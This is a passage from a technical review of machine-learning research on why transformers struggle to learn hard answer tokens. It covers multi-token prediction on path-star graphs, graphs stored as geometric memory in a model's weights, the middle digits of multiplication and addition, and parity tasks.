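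*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) trains one encoder on the start of a sequence and a second on its end. The model uses both to predict the token just after the start and the token just before the end. For example, if the start is the prompt and the centre, and the end is the final 7, it has to predict the 2 that comes before the 7. If the end is "2 7", it has to predict the 8. Every step of the backward search therefore gets its own loss term. When the researchers removed either the second encoder or the backward predictions, accuracy fell to chance. They also trained small networks to predict future nodes from the model's state at the first answer position, and found that information about the last nodes appeared there earliest in training.

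Hu and colleagues prove that once a network has learned the cheat perfectly, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity over all the input bits. Their backward predictions avoid this problem because they continue to produce gradients that the cheat can't eliminate.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes a method that doesn't need a second encoder. A small network receives the transformer's current state and the correct next token, and learns to predict the transformer's next state. That state determines the whole distribution over the following token, so it provides more information to learn from than one correct token. Applying the small network repeatedly also makes it possible to train it on states several steps ahead.

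*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) changes generation as well as training. At chosen positions, the model feeds its internal state back into its input τ times before it writes a token, and the loss trains these extra states to predict the next τ tokens. The extra states can all attend to one another, so a later one can correct the first. In Sudoku, for example, a blank cell may allow both 1 and 3 until it becomes clear that a later cell must hold the 3.

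Some of the benefit of latent lookahead comes from extra computation alone. On 4×4 Sudoku, a model with ordinary training solved 78 per cent of puzzles, and adding blank "pause" tokens raised this to 86 per cent without any lookahead loss. Latent lookahead reached 93.5 per cent. On 9×9 Sudoku, pause tokens didn't help, so the improvement from latent lookahead there must have another source.

Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) keep the targets unchanged in *Soft Teacher Forcing* but change the answer prefix. They replace each correct token's embedding with a blend that gives weight 1 − α to the correct token and α to the model's own prediction. This supplies no future tokens, but it could weaken the cheat. On a graph with five paths, if the model gives the five possible first nodes equal probability, the correct node's share of the blend is 1 − 0.8α. At α = 0.5 that is 60 per cent, which is still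 enough to identify the node. The cheat would fail only when α is close to 1. In their distribution, α exceeds 0.9 about 40 per cent of the time, so the method might help on path-star graphs, but they tested it only on mathematics problems.

The table compares these methods. Graph sizes give the number of paths and then the nodes per path.

| Method | Result on a task with a hard early token | Cost compared with next-token training |
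|---|---|---|
| Parallel heads | Solved 2 × 5; mixed results on 5 × 5 | One extra head per additional token during training |
| Joint prediction | Solved 2 × 5, 2 × 10 and 5 × 5, but not fully 7 × 7 within 20,000 steps | 11.3 million parameters instead of 10.7 million |
| Belief State Transformer | Solved 2 × 5, 5 × 5 and 2 × 20 | 15 times slower training, twice the encoder parameters |
| Next-latent prediction | Better lookahead planning than next-token training | A small extra network during training |
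| Latent lookahead | 35.5 per cent on 9×9 Sudoku, against 12.5 | About τ passes through the network per training step, and extra states during generation |
| Soft teacher forcing | None; 49.3 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 44.7 | 42 per cent more training time, 14 per cent more memory |

A method that helps on these puzzles can make next-token predictions slightly worse. When Ahn and colleagues trained a 162-million-parameter model on web text, joint prediction raised its next-token loss from 3.06 to between 3.10 and 3.12, though they hadn't tuned the method for text. On short children's stories, the original Belief State Transformer had a loss of 1.013, compared with 0.929 for an ordinary transformer. Hu and colleagues then built a version that shares one encoder, samples only 2 per cent of the possible pairs of starts and ends, and gives most of the weight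 to the next-token loss. This version reached a loss of 0.926, but trained about four times as slowly as the ordinary transformer. Their results on path-star graphs come from the original version, which is even slower.

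## The same graph stored in the model's weights

Multi-token prediction helps a network learn the first node of a path by giving it more tokens to predict. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a network can also learn this node without help from the rest of the answer if it stores one fixed graph in its weights instead of reading a new graph in every prompt.

### One graph, taught edge by edge

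In this version of the task, every example comes from the same path-star graph, so a node's label always refers to the same node. The prompt contains no edge list. The network learns the graph from edge examples, which are two-token sequences made up of a node and one of its neighbours. Together they cover every edge in both directions.

Path examples train the network on the task itself: the prompt is the last node of a path, and the answer is the whole path from the centre to that node. If the earlier three-path graph were the fixed graph, the prompt "7" would have the answer "4 8 2 7". Noroozizadeh and colleagues train the network on paths to 75 per cent of the last nodes and test it on the rest. The network has seen every edge of a test path separately, but never two of them in the same example. Paths share only the centre, so no other part of a training path appears in a test path.

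They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on three graphs, using a mix of edge and path examples. In the table, the path length includes the centre, and the other columns can be calculated from the number and length of the paths.

| Paths | Path length | Nodes in the graph | Backward look-ups to the first node | Chance at the first node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 20,001 | 3 | 0.02% |
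| 10,000 | 6 | 50,001 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 90,001 | 8 | 0.01% |

The transformer and Mamba both predicted held-out paths with up to 100 per cent accuracy on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe accuracy across the large graphs as "perfect or highly non-trivial". Guessing can't explain this, because even a network that ruled out every first node seen in training paths would have 2,500 candidates left and would be right 0.04 per cent of the time. With the graph in the prompt, the same kind of network fails even when the graph has only two paths.

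### Where the argument for failure breaks down

In Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation, the network learns the Clever Hans cheat and then can't learn the first node from the loss on that node alone. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tried to find which of these two stages doesn't apply when the graph is stored in the model's weights.

The network might learn the cheat more slowly here, because to predict the node after 8 it must recall an edge from its weights instead of copying from the prompt. The later nodes might then keep a large loss for longer and continue to train the backward search. If so, the network should learn the nodes from right to left, as GPT-2 Large did under teacherless training. But the transformer and Mamba learned them in no particular order. This counts against the idea, although the later nodes could still have helped in some way that didn't affect the order.

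In a more direct test, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on the first node alone, removing the loss on every other answer token but keeping the edge examples. Both networks still learned to predict the first node for held-out paths, again with up to 100 per cent accuracy. With the graph in the prompt, networks trained on the first node alone had stayed at chance. The second stage is therefore the one that fails when the graph is in the weights, because the first node can then be learned by itself.

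Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe their task as free of all step-by-step guidance, but the reversed edge examples, such as "7 2" and "2 8", train the network on the look-ups that the backward solution would chain together. No example shows how to chain them, so the network does get no guidance on the composition itself. The experiment shows that the network doesn't need the rest of the answer, but not that the first node's loss would be enough without the edge examples.

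### Two ways to store an edge

The usual theory of how a network stores facts is associative memory, which works like a look-up table. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) gives a typical formulation, with countries and their capitals as the example. Every token has a random vector as its embedding, and a matrix of weights stores which tokens go together. For a graph, let Φ(u) be the embedding of node u. The matrix and the score for v as the neighbour of u are

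W = Σ Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ, summed over all edges (u, v)

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the score is close to 1 if u and v share an edge and close to 0 otherwise. The embeddings themselves contain no information about the graph.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues contrast this with geometric memory, in which the embeddings store the graph and the score is simply their dot product:

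score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Training has to move neighbours towards each other to get the edges right. In a summary for non-specialists, Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare associative memory to a two-column table of adjacent countries and geometric memory to an atlas.

The three-path graph shows why the difference matters. Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and the three paths point in directions 120 degrees apart. The embedding of the middle node in each path has length 1, and the embeddings of its two neighbours have length 0.71. The table lists the scores of the three candidates for the first node under each kind of memory when the goal is 7.

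| Candidate | Table, one look-up from 7 | Table, two look-ups from 7 | Dot product with 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

A single look-up from node 7 finds node 2 and gives all three candidates the same score. The network has to apply the table twice to find node 8, and with paths of length 10 it would have to apply it eight times. The dot product identifies node 8 in one step. The network only needs to learn to output the neighbour of the centre that lies closest to the goal, which takes the same number of steps for a path of any length.

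This also removes the reason for the blind search described earlier, in which the loss stays flat until every look-up is right. With a geometry, moving 7 and 8 slightly closer together makes 8 slightly more probable, so the loss can fall gradually.

It probably also explains why storing the graph matters so much. When every prompt contains a new graph, the embedding of node 7 can't record which path the node is on, so the network would have to work out a new arrangement for each prompt.

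### From single edges to whole paths

It isn't obvious that training on edge examples should bring the embeddings of a path's two ends closer together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that three successive nodes could have the embeddings (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Neighbouring nodes then have overlapping embeddings, but the first and third are perpendicular, so the embeddings store every edge but don't represent the path.

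The useful kind of geometry comes from the eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. The entries of Aᵏ count the routes of k steps between two nodes. Raising A to the power k raises each of its eigenvalues to the power k, so the largest soon dominate as k grows. If one eigenvalue is twice as large as another, its component is 32 times as strong in A⁵. Embeddings built mainly from the top eigenvectors therefore reflect connections over many steps, even though A records only single edges.

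The two-dimensional embeddings in the example are of this kind. The top eigenvector of the three-path graph gives every node a positive value, so it doesn't separate the paths. The next-largest eigenvalue, √2, has two independent eigenvectors, which together place the paths 120 degrees apart. They also put the centre at zero, so a network needs more dimensions to store the centre's edges.

### Tests of the geometric explanation

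Noroozizadeh and colleagues held out the path examples for some paths, then compared the embeddings of those paths' first and last nodes. These were clearly closer together when they came from the same path than when they came from different paths. The network was never trained on path examples for these paths, so it must have arranged their nodes using the edges.

To test whether the network needs this arrangement, they froze the token embeddings at their random initial values and trained everything else as before. The network failed to learn the task, even after 50,000 passes through the data. A network that could easily learn to chain look-ups should have succeeded, since it could still store the edges in its other weights.

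Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. With 50,001 nodes and 384 dimensions, the frozen embeddings hold about 19 million parameters, nearly half of the network. The network probably did not fail for lack of space. Storing both directions of every edge takes about 1.6 million bits, and the remaining 21 million parameters could hold roughly 76 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. But freezing the embeddings may have made training harder in other ways. The test would be more convincing if it also showed that the frozen network had learned the individual edges of the large graph.

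In another experiment, the network learned only the edges before any training on paths. Its embeddings still grouped the nodes by path, though less clearly than with mixed training, and Mamba's grouping was stronger than the transformer's. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to find paths, it reached high accuracy on held-out paths, but the accuracy usually collapsed soon after with further fine-tuning, which often damages what a network has stored. Picking the best moment of a run overstates the result, but with thousands of paths to choose from, even a brief peak can't be luck, so training on the edges alone must have arranged the nodes in a way the network could use to find paths.

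**Reversed edges.** On the large graphs, the network needed edge examples in both directions. With forward edges only, it struggled to write held-out paths in either direction. With reversed edges only, it could write paths on the smaller of these graphs backwards, a task that requires one look-up per node, but not forwards. This resembles the reversal curse, in which language models trained to recall B from A tend to fail at recalling A from B. Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't know whether missing directions damage the geometry or only the network's ability to retrieve from it. On very small graphs, the geometry appeared even with edges in one direction.

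The path prompts also ended in blank pause tokens for extra computation, and adding more of them made the network learn faster. For the three large graphs, the number of pause tokens equals the path length, so the network would have room for one look-up per token. A single comparison of embeddings shouldn't need that much, so the faster learning may mean that the network also does some searching step by step. None of these tests traces how the trained network arrives at a particular first node.

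The network also had some success on a harder graph, in which every node between the centre and the leaves has two children, so each step requires a choice. When the test paths came from branches that contained no training paths, its accuracy was much lower but still above chance.

### Memorised edges and a general rule

The network has to memorise the edges, because it can't infer from the rest of the graph that, for example, node 2 is next to node 7. Yet it correctly predicts the first node of a path to goals on which it was never trained. By the definition used so far, the mechanism at that position is general, although it works only for this graph. A network can therefore both memorise facts and generalise from them, and whether it does seems to depend on how it stores the facts.

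Under the lost-help explanation, then, the network fails only if it loses the other answer tokens' signal and nothing else it learns helps it find the first node. Here, training on the edge examples produces an arrangement that makes the intermediate steps of the search unnecessary. Frydenlund's mixed path lengths also provided help from separate examples, which required shorter searches.

A negative result by Siwei Wang and colleagues (2024) fits this reading. They trained models on paths through stored graphs of fewer than 500 nodes, and the models could reproduce only paths or parts of paths they had already seen. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data had no separate edge examples, but nobody has yet tested this by adding such examples to the same set-up.

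### Why the geometry wins is unknown

Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider several reasons why a network might store a graph as a geometry instead of a look-up table, and argue that none is sufficient. Networks trained on edges alone still develop a geometry, so training on paths doesn't explain it. Lack of room for a table doesn't explain it either. They tested small networks on four tiny graphs, including a ring of 15 nodes and a path-star graph with four paths of length 4. The networks could fit all four graphs with frozen embeddings, and so with a table, but the same networks developed a geometry when the embeddings were trainable.

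A table is also easy to find. Suppose training maximises the total score of the true edges, Σ Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). The gradient with respect to W is Σ Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ, which is exactly the table, so one large step is enough to store it. With the usual cross-entropy loss and 512-dimensional frozen embeddings, the table took two steps to form. With trainable embeddings, the geometry took about 100 steps on the tiny path-star graph and about 200 in a wider set of runs. The comparison is imperfect because the table formed at a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for the geometry to form at all. Still, these results make it hard to argue that gradient descent reaches the geometry simply because it finds the geometry first.

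Compactness doesn't decide between a table and a geometry either. A rule usually takes far less space than a list of its answers, but a path-star graph has almost exactly as many edges as nodes. For the graph with 10,000 paths of length 6, by their rough count, a table needs log₂ 50,001 ≈ 16 bits per edge, or 31 bits to store both directions, and a geometry that keeps the paths apart needs about log₂ 10,000 × log₂ 6 ≈ 34 bits per node.

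They made more progress with a simpler model that consists only of embeddings and can't hold an ordinary table. If V is the matrix of embeddings and η the learning rate, each training step changes V by

ΔV = η C V, where C = (T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ

T contains the true probability of each neighbour and P contains the model's predictions, so C contains the residuals. At the start, C's eigenvalues are almost all negative. Each step multiplies the part of V along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 + ηλ, which shrinks that part when λ is negative. The top eigenvalues are closest to zero and reach it first, so those parts of V remain while the others shrink away. This happened even with 100-dimensional embeddings for graphs of about 15 nodes, so the model wasn't short of dimensions. The derivation is informal and assumes without proof that the eigenvectors stay the same throughout training. It also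 can't explain why a deeper network that could store either a geometry or a table learns the geometry.

A network sometimes stores the graph as a look-up table instead of a geometry. On the ring of 15 nodes, a network whose embeddings started at GPT's usual small scale developed a geometry without any regularisation. When the embeddings started 50 times larger and the learning rate was low, the network learned a pure look-up table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, restored the geometry.

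It's also unclear how far this applies to language. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used small and medium-sized networks on artificial graphs, and they note that studies of whether language models can combine two stored facts to answer a question have had mixed results. Facts in text also involve many different relations, which closeness alone can't represent. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a theoretical solution in which a subject's embedding is a sum of vectors for its attributes, and a later layer picks out the attribute needed to answer the question. A person's embedding might then combine a birthplace and an occupation, so people born in the same city would have related embeddings even if no training text mentions them together.

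## The digits of a product or a sum

The path-star task has one hard token, which always comes right after the centre. In arithmetic, several digits of an answer can be hard. Which digits are hard depends on the operation and the order in which the model writes them. When small transformers learn to multiply two four-digit numbers, they often learn the digits at both ends of the answer but get stuck on the ones in the middle.

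### One multiplication by hand

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, use the example 8331 × 5015, which equals 41,779,965. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that 8331 has a₀ = 1, a₁ = 3, a₂ = 3 and a₃ = 8. Long multiplication adds up the products aᵢbⱼ in columns, and column k contains the products with i + j = k. If sₖ is the sum of column k and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column before, then

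ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

Here ĉₖ is the running sum. Its last digit is the output digit cₖ, and the rest is the next carry. The four products in column 3 add up to 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48. The carry from column 2 is 1, so the running sum is 49, and we write 9 and carry 4.

| Output digit | Products in its column | Running sum | Digit written | Products in this and earlier columns | Products needed if earlier digits are visible |
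|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| c₁ | 2 | 16 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| c₂ | 3 | 19 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| c₃ | 4 | 49 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| c₄ | 3 | 27 | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| c₅ | 2 | 17 | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| c₆ | 1 | 41 | 1 | 16 | 6 |
| c₇ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 3 |

Bai and colleagues' models write the least significant digit first, so the answer digits from earlier columns are already in the input when a model predicts the digit cₖ. Those digits don't show the carries, but they help to work them out. Bai and colleagues write that a model must use every product up to column k to determine cₖ, which would make the last digits the hardest, but this doesn't account for the earlier answer digits.

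For c₄, the products in column 2 add up to 18, and the carry into a column is never more than 35, so the carry out of column 2 is between 1 and 5. Column 3 adds up to 48 and its written digit is 9, so the carry into it must end in 1, and the only such number between 1 and 5 is 1 itself. The 10 products in columns 2, 3 and 4 are therefore enough, instead of 13. The last column of the table gives the number of products this method needs, which is low at both ends and peaks in the middle.

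### Loss and gradient at each digit

Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 problems. They used ordinary next-token training and recorded the loss and the gradient norm separately for each output digit.

The losses and gradients at c₀, c₁ and c₇ fell to nearly zero almost immediately. The model learned c₂ later, but never learned c₃ to c₆. After that, only these four digits still had substantial gradients, yet their losses plateaued. A network with 12 layers and eight heads showed the same pattern.

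Drowning out can't explain this plateau. As the gradient formula predicts, the easy digits stopped contributing to the update once the model had fitted them. Almost the whole update then came from the middle digits, but the model still made no progress on them. We can't tell from this experiment whether lost help played a part, because the researchers never hid the answer prefix to see whether c₇ would then help the model learn the middle digits.

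### Stuck, not memorised

After 60 passes through the data, the model still got about 1 per cent of answers entirely right, on both training and validation problems. Learning of the middle digits had therefore stalled, whereas path-star networks had memorised their hard token.

The larger network, at least, had enough parameters to memorise them. Four digits take 4 × log₂ 10 ≈ 13.3 bits per problem, or about 1.1 million bits for the whole training set. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing them takes about 300,000 parameters, and a 12-layer transformer of ordinary width has far more. Training time may be a better explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their from-scratch path-star networks for up to 500 passes at ten times the learning rate, so the multiplication model might also have started to memorise with more training.

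It's less clear how close to chance the middle digits were. Bai and colleagues report a digit-level accuracy of about 81 per cent. If the other four digits were always right, the middle four would average 62 per cent, far above the 10 per cent expected by chance. But if errors in those four digits were independent, 15 per cent of whole answers would be correct, and only 1 per cent were. The 81 per cent figure may include other tokens that the model always gets right.

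Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, give a clearer picture. They trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit multiplication, drawing the digits of every problem at random. There are 10 billion such problems and the model saw only about 128,000, so it had almost no chance to memorise any. Its percentage accuracy at each digit, from the smallest to the largest, was:

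| c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₅ | c₆ | c₇ | c₈ | c₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.6 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 13.4 | 39.9 | 91.3 |

Accuracy on digits c₃ to c₆ was at chance. Reversing the order of the answer's digits hardly changed this in a one-layer model. Fixing some digits of the second factor at zero raised accuracy, because it leaves fewer products to add in each column. When the second factor had only one non-zero digit, accuracy was at least 94 per cent on every output digit.

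### What a successful model computes

Bai and colleagues compared their failed model with one of the same size that reached 100 per cent on test problems. They trained the successful model with implicit chain-of-thought, a method developed earlier by Deng and colleagues. At first, the training text contains the intermediate products and running totals between the problem and the answer. After each pass through the data, the researchers delete eight more of these tokens, starting from the left, until only the problem and the answer remain. The model learns by next-token prediction throughout, and only the training text changes.

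The researchers then traced how the trained model finds a digit. In the first layer, each attention head at a given position attends to only one pair of digits. At the position of b₂, for example, one head attends to a₁ and b₁ and another to a₀ and b₂. In the second layer, when the model is about to write c₂, two heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs it needs. The model therefore does part of the computation at earlier tokens, including digits of the problem itself, and uses the results later.

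An attention head can't multiply two digits just by attending to them. If it gives weight α to one digit and 1 − α to the other, its output is roughly αA + (1 − α)B, where A and B are vectors for the two digits. This output identifies the pair, but other parts of the network have to compute the product from it.

Two tests showed that the failed model lacked this mechanism. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the problem, the successful model's middle digits responded to the digits they should depend on, while the failed model's did not respond to some of them. They also trained linear probes, simple regressions that estimate a quantity from the network's internal state. The probes recovered the running sum ĉₖ much more accurately from the successful model.

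### A loss on the running sum

To check that the running sum was the missing piece, Bai and colleagues added a second loss that trains the model to represent it. They attached a linear output to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict ĉₖ at the position where the model writes cₖ. The total loss is

L = L_next-token + λ · ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σₖ (zₖʰ − ĉₖ)²

where zₖʰ is the prediction from head h. For 8331 × 5015, the targets are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. The two-layer model now got 99 per cent of answers right, compared with under 1 per cent without the extra loss. It again learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, then c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅.

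The running sum is much easier to learn than the digit, and a rough calculation may explain why. The calculation assumes that all digits are random and that the network can already compute the carry into column 3. It also assumes that the network learns the column's four products one at a time, using the best possible estimate for those it hasn't learned.

| Products the network includes | Accuracy on the digit c₃ | Squared error left in the running sum |
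|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 1 of 4 | 11.6% | 75% |
| 2 of 4 | 14.5% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 27.0% | 25% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 0% |

Each product removes a quarter of the error in the running sum, so gradient descent can learn the products one by one. The first two products together improve prediction of the digit itself by less than four percentage points, because taking the last digit of a sum discards most of the information in a partial sum. Parity is the extreme case of this loss, and the remedy resembles the slope labels that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added to their parity task.

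The added loss works with every easy digit still in place, so those digits didn't have to be removed. But someone must know the right intermediate quantity and compute it for every example. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their fix is specific to multiplication.

### Spaces between the digits

A change of format can also make the middle digits learnable. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters on a million four-digit multiplications. In one format the digits were adjacent, and in the other a space token separated them. The models wrote the most significant digit first and had no intermediate steps to learn from.

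Three runs with spaces reached 89, 80 and 78 per cent on held-out problems, while the single run without spaces reached 1 per cent. With spaces, the model learned c₀ and c₇ first, then c₁ and c₆, then c₂ and c₅, and finally c₃ and c₄. Without spaces, the middle digits had not converged after 200,000 steps. Satariyan and colleagues report errors only on held-out problems, so we don't know whether the model without spaces had memorised its middle digits or was on a plateau.

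The leading digit of a product usually depends only on the product's rough size, which may explain why c₇ was among the first digits learned even though the model had to write it before any other. For example, 83 × 50 = 4150 and 84 × 51 = 4284, so 8331 × 5015 must start with a 4, and we don't have to work out any carries to see this. The middle digits can't be approximated this way.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because a transformer predicts each token from its internal state at the previous position. In the compact format, that position holds the previous digit, so the state has to both represent that digit and predict the next one. A space has no digit to represent, so the state there can be used for the prediction.

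To see what the model's state at the space before c₃ contains, researchers ran pairs of problems in which the carry into column 3 was 5 in one and 10 in the other, while the column sums were almost always equal. Copying the state from one problem into the other after the fifth of the six layers made the model write the digit implied by the copied problem's carry in 84 per cent of cases. The state may hold either the carry or the running sum, since the test can't distinguish them when the column sums match. The remaining errors were nearly always off by one, as we would expect from a slightly wrong carry.

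The explanation is still untested. The spaces also give the model more positions to compute in and change how the digits line up. Satariyan and colleagues propose putting spaces only in the problem or only in the answer, or using a different filler token, to find out which of these effects matters.

### Representation or objective

The spaced models learned the middle digits through ordinary next-token training with the correct answer prefix, so that kind of training doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning them. The spaces also added easy tokens to the loss, which should have made the middle digits harder to learn if easy tokens interfere with learning hard ones.

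The compact format may also work. For five-digit multiplication, Qiu and colleagues combined more layers, reversed answers, and extra training problems in which the second factor has only one non-zero digit.

| Changes to the one-layer baseline | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers and reversed answers | 8.7% |
| More layers and simple problems | 64.9% |
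| All three | 99.9% |

With the loss unchanged, the simple problems made the largest difference once the network was deep enough. They play the same role as short paths in Frydenlund's graph experiments.

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, attributes a result of 79.1 per cent to depth alone. This is probably misleading, because the training data probably included simple problems too. The 2024 paper reports the same figure for 12 layers, and the eight-layer result in that comparison matches the 64.9 per cent obtained with simple problems.

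Wei (2026) makes the strongest claim about how numbers are represented in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that multiplication seems to need information from distant digits only because researchers write the numbers in a line. Wei arranged the products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours repeatedly until the answer appeared along one edge. After training on numbers of up to 6 bits, the network multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error in tests.

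This experiment changes the representation and also supplies intermediate quantities that the network would otherwise have to discover. The grid already contains every product, and the training data give the correct next state of the grid at each step. Transformers trained on the same steps also predicted single steps perfectly, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers when they had to apply the rule repeatedly. Wei shows that a suitable layout and a local rule can work extremely well together, but doesn't show that layout alone would be enough for a transformer trained only on final answers.

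Representation and objective are also hard to separate in principle, because the choice of tokens determines what each term of the loss covers. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers on three-digit addition, using either one token per digit or one token per number, and varied the format of the problem and the answer separately. With single-token answers, a model has to work out all three digits to get any term of the loss right, and no term shows which digit was wrong.

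Training progressed similarly in models with the same answer format, whatever the format of the problem. But the problem format clearly affected the best accuracy when the answer was a single token. Those models averaged 98.9 per cent with one problem format and 85.3 per cent with the other, while models with digit answers averaged 100 and 98.6 per cent.

### Addition and the order of the digits

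Addition is easier than multiplication because each column has only one pair of digits and the carry is 0 or 1. But when a model writes the answer in the usual left-to-right order, the first digit can depend on carries from columns the model hasn't reached. For example, 357 + 642 = 999 but 358 + 642 = 1000, so changing the last digit of the first number can change every digit of the answer.

Such long chains of carries are rare. If the next column adds up to 8 or less, it can't produce a carry, and if it adds up to 10 or more, it always does. If it adds up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the column after that. With random digits this happens in one column out of ten, so looking one column ahead is enough in nine cases out of ten.

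Writing the ones digit first removes the need to look ahead. The model can then also work out each carry from the answer prefix, because a column produced a carry exactly when its two input digits add up to more than the digit written below them. As on the reversed graphs, reading the prefix is a step of the full solution. In 2024 experiments by Qiu and colleagues on multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit, which needs similar carries, reversing the answer raised accuracy from 89.8 to 99.3 per cent in a one-layer model with three heads.

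*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes transformers that learn four-digit addition abruptly after a plateau, even in the favourable, reversed order. During the plateau they already predict the final carry, which is the last token of the answer. They may learn this token early because, by the rule above, it takes only one comparison between the last pair of digits and the digit just written.

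Bachmann and Nagarajan used three-digit addition to look for the Clever Hans cheat outside graph tasks. They trained one GPT-Mini model with the answer's digits in the ordinary order, one with the digits reversed, and a teacherless one with the digits in the ordinary order but the answer hidden from the model. The reversed model needed the fewest examples, followed by the teacherless model and then the ordinary one. Bachmann and Nagarajan take this as a hint that the ordinary model learns some form of the cheat, although they say it is hard to identify exactly which form in addition.

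One possible cheat uses the answer's hundreds digit to find its tens digit. In 357 + 642, the tens column adds up to 9, so the tens digit of the answer must be 9 or 0, depending on whether a carry arrives from the units. If the model has already seen the correct hundreds digit, it can tell whether the tens column produced a carry, and so which of the two digits is right, without looking at the units. This works only when the column adds up to exactly 9, so the model still has to use the units in the other nine cases out of ten. Such a limited cheat could slow learning, but we wouldn't expect it to prevent learning. Teacherless training could also have helped for some other reason.

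### What the loss rewards and what the task requires

Baeumel and colleagues distinguish the gradient reward from the task requirement, and the distinction applies to all these cases. The gradient reward comes from the loss at a position, which rewards only the correct current token. The task requirement is everything the model has to work out to get that token right. In addition, the two match when the model writes the least significant digit first. When it writes the most significant digit first, the reward still covers one digit, but the model also has to know whether the lower digits will produce a carry into it.

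They tested this with linear probes at the equals sign, where the model is about to write the first digit. The table shows how often a probe in the last layer correctly identified the second and third digits of the answer. Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

| Format of the problem (answer in digits) | Digit probed | Smallest digit first | Largest digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
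| Digits | Second | 11% | 29% |
| Digits | Third | 10% | 13% |
| Single tokens | Second | 12% | 69% |
| Single tokens | Third | 18% | 56% |

The models barely represented later digits unless the task required them, in which case information about those digits appeared even though the loss at that position did not include them. The probed models that wrote the most significant digit first solved all the test problems, so the loss on the first digit and those after it was enough to teach them to look ahead.

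The probe results don't show exactly what the models computed. If the digits are random, a probe could correctly predict the tens digit about 19 per cent of the time from a network that encoded only whether the tens column produced a carry. The 29 per cent result is not far above this, but the 69 per cent result means that the model with single-token inputs had computed much more than the carry.

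Baeumel and colleagues also overstate how narrow the reward is. In a transformer, later positions can attend to the equals sign, so the losses on the second and third digits also send gradient back to the state there and could train the model to prepare later digits early. When the least significant digit came first, the models barely did this, perhaps because each digit was easy enough to work out when the model reached it.

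## Parity rules: whether the rule or the examples are learned first

Networks memorised the first node of a path-star graph but got stuck on the middle digits of a product. These tasks differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell why the outcomes differed. Parity, whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, is a cleaner test. Researchers can make the rule harder by adding bits. Parity gradients cancel because no smaller subset of the bits helps predict the answer.

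### Random bits and rule bits

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained models on strings of 36 bits. They divided each string into groups of G bits and allowed only strings in which every group has an even number of ones. This is a string of that kind for G = 6, with spaces added to show the groups and the last bit of each:

```
01011 1   11000 0   00100 1   11101 0   10001 0   01110 1
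```

The first five bits of each group are random, and together they determine the sixth. The first group begins with 01011, which contains three ones, so its sixth bit has to be 1 to make the number of ones even.

There is no separate prompt, so a next-token model has to predict all 36 bits, each from the bits before it. No model can predict the 30 random bits of a new string better than chance, so a model can fit these bits in the training strings only by memorising them. It can fit the six rule bits either by memorising them or by learning a general mechanism that computes the parity of the current group.

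We can calculate what each option does to the loss with 4,096 training strings:

| What the model has learned | Loss on training strings | Loss on new strings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every bit has probability ½) | 24.95 | 24.95 |
| The rule | 20.79 | 20.79 |
| The training strings | 8.32 | very high |

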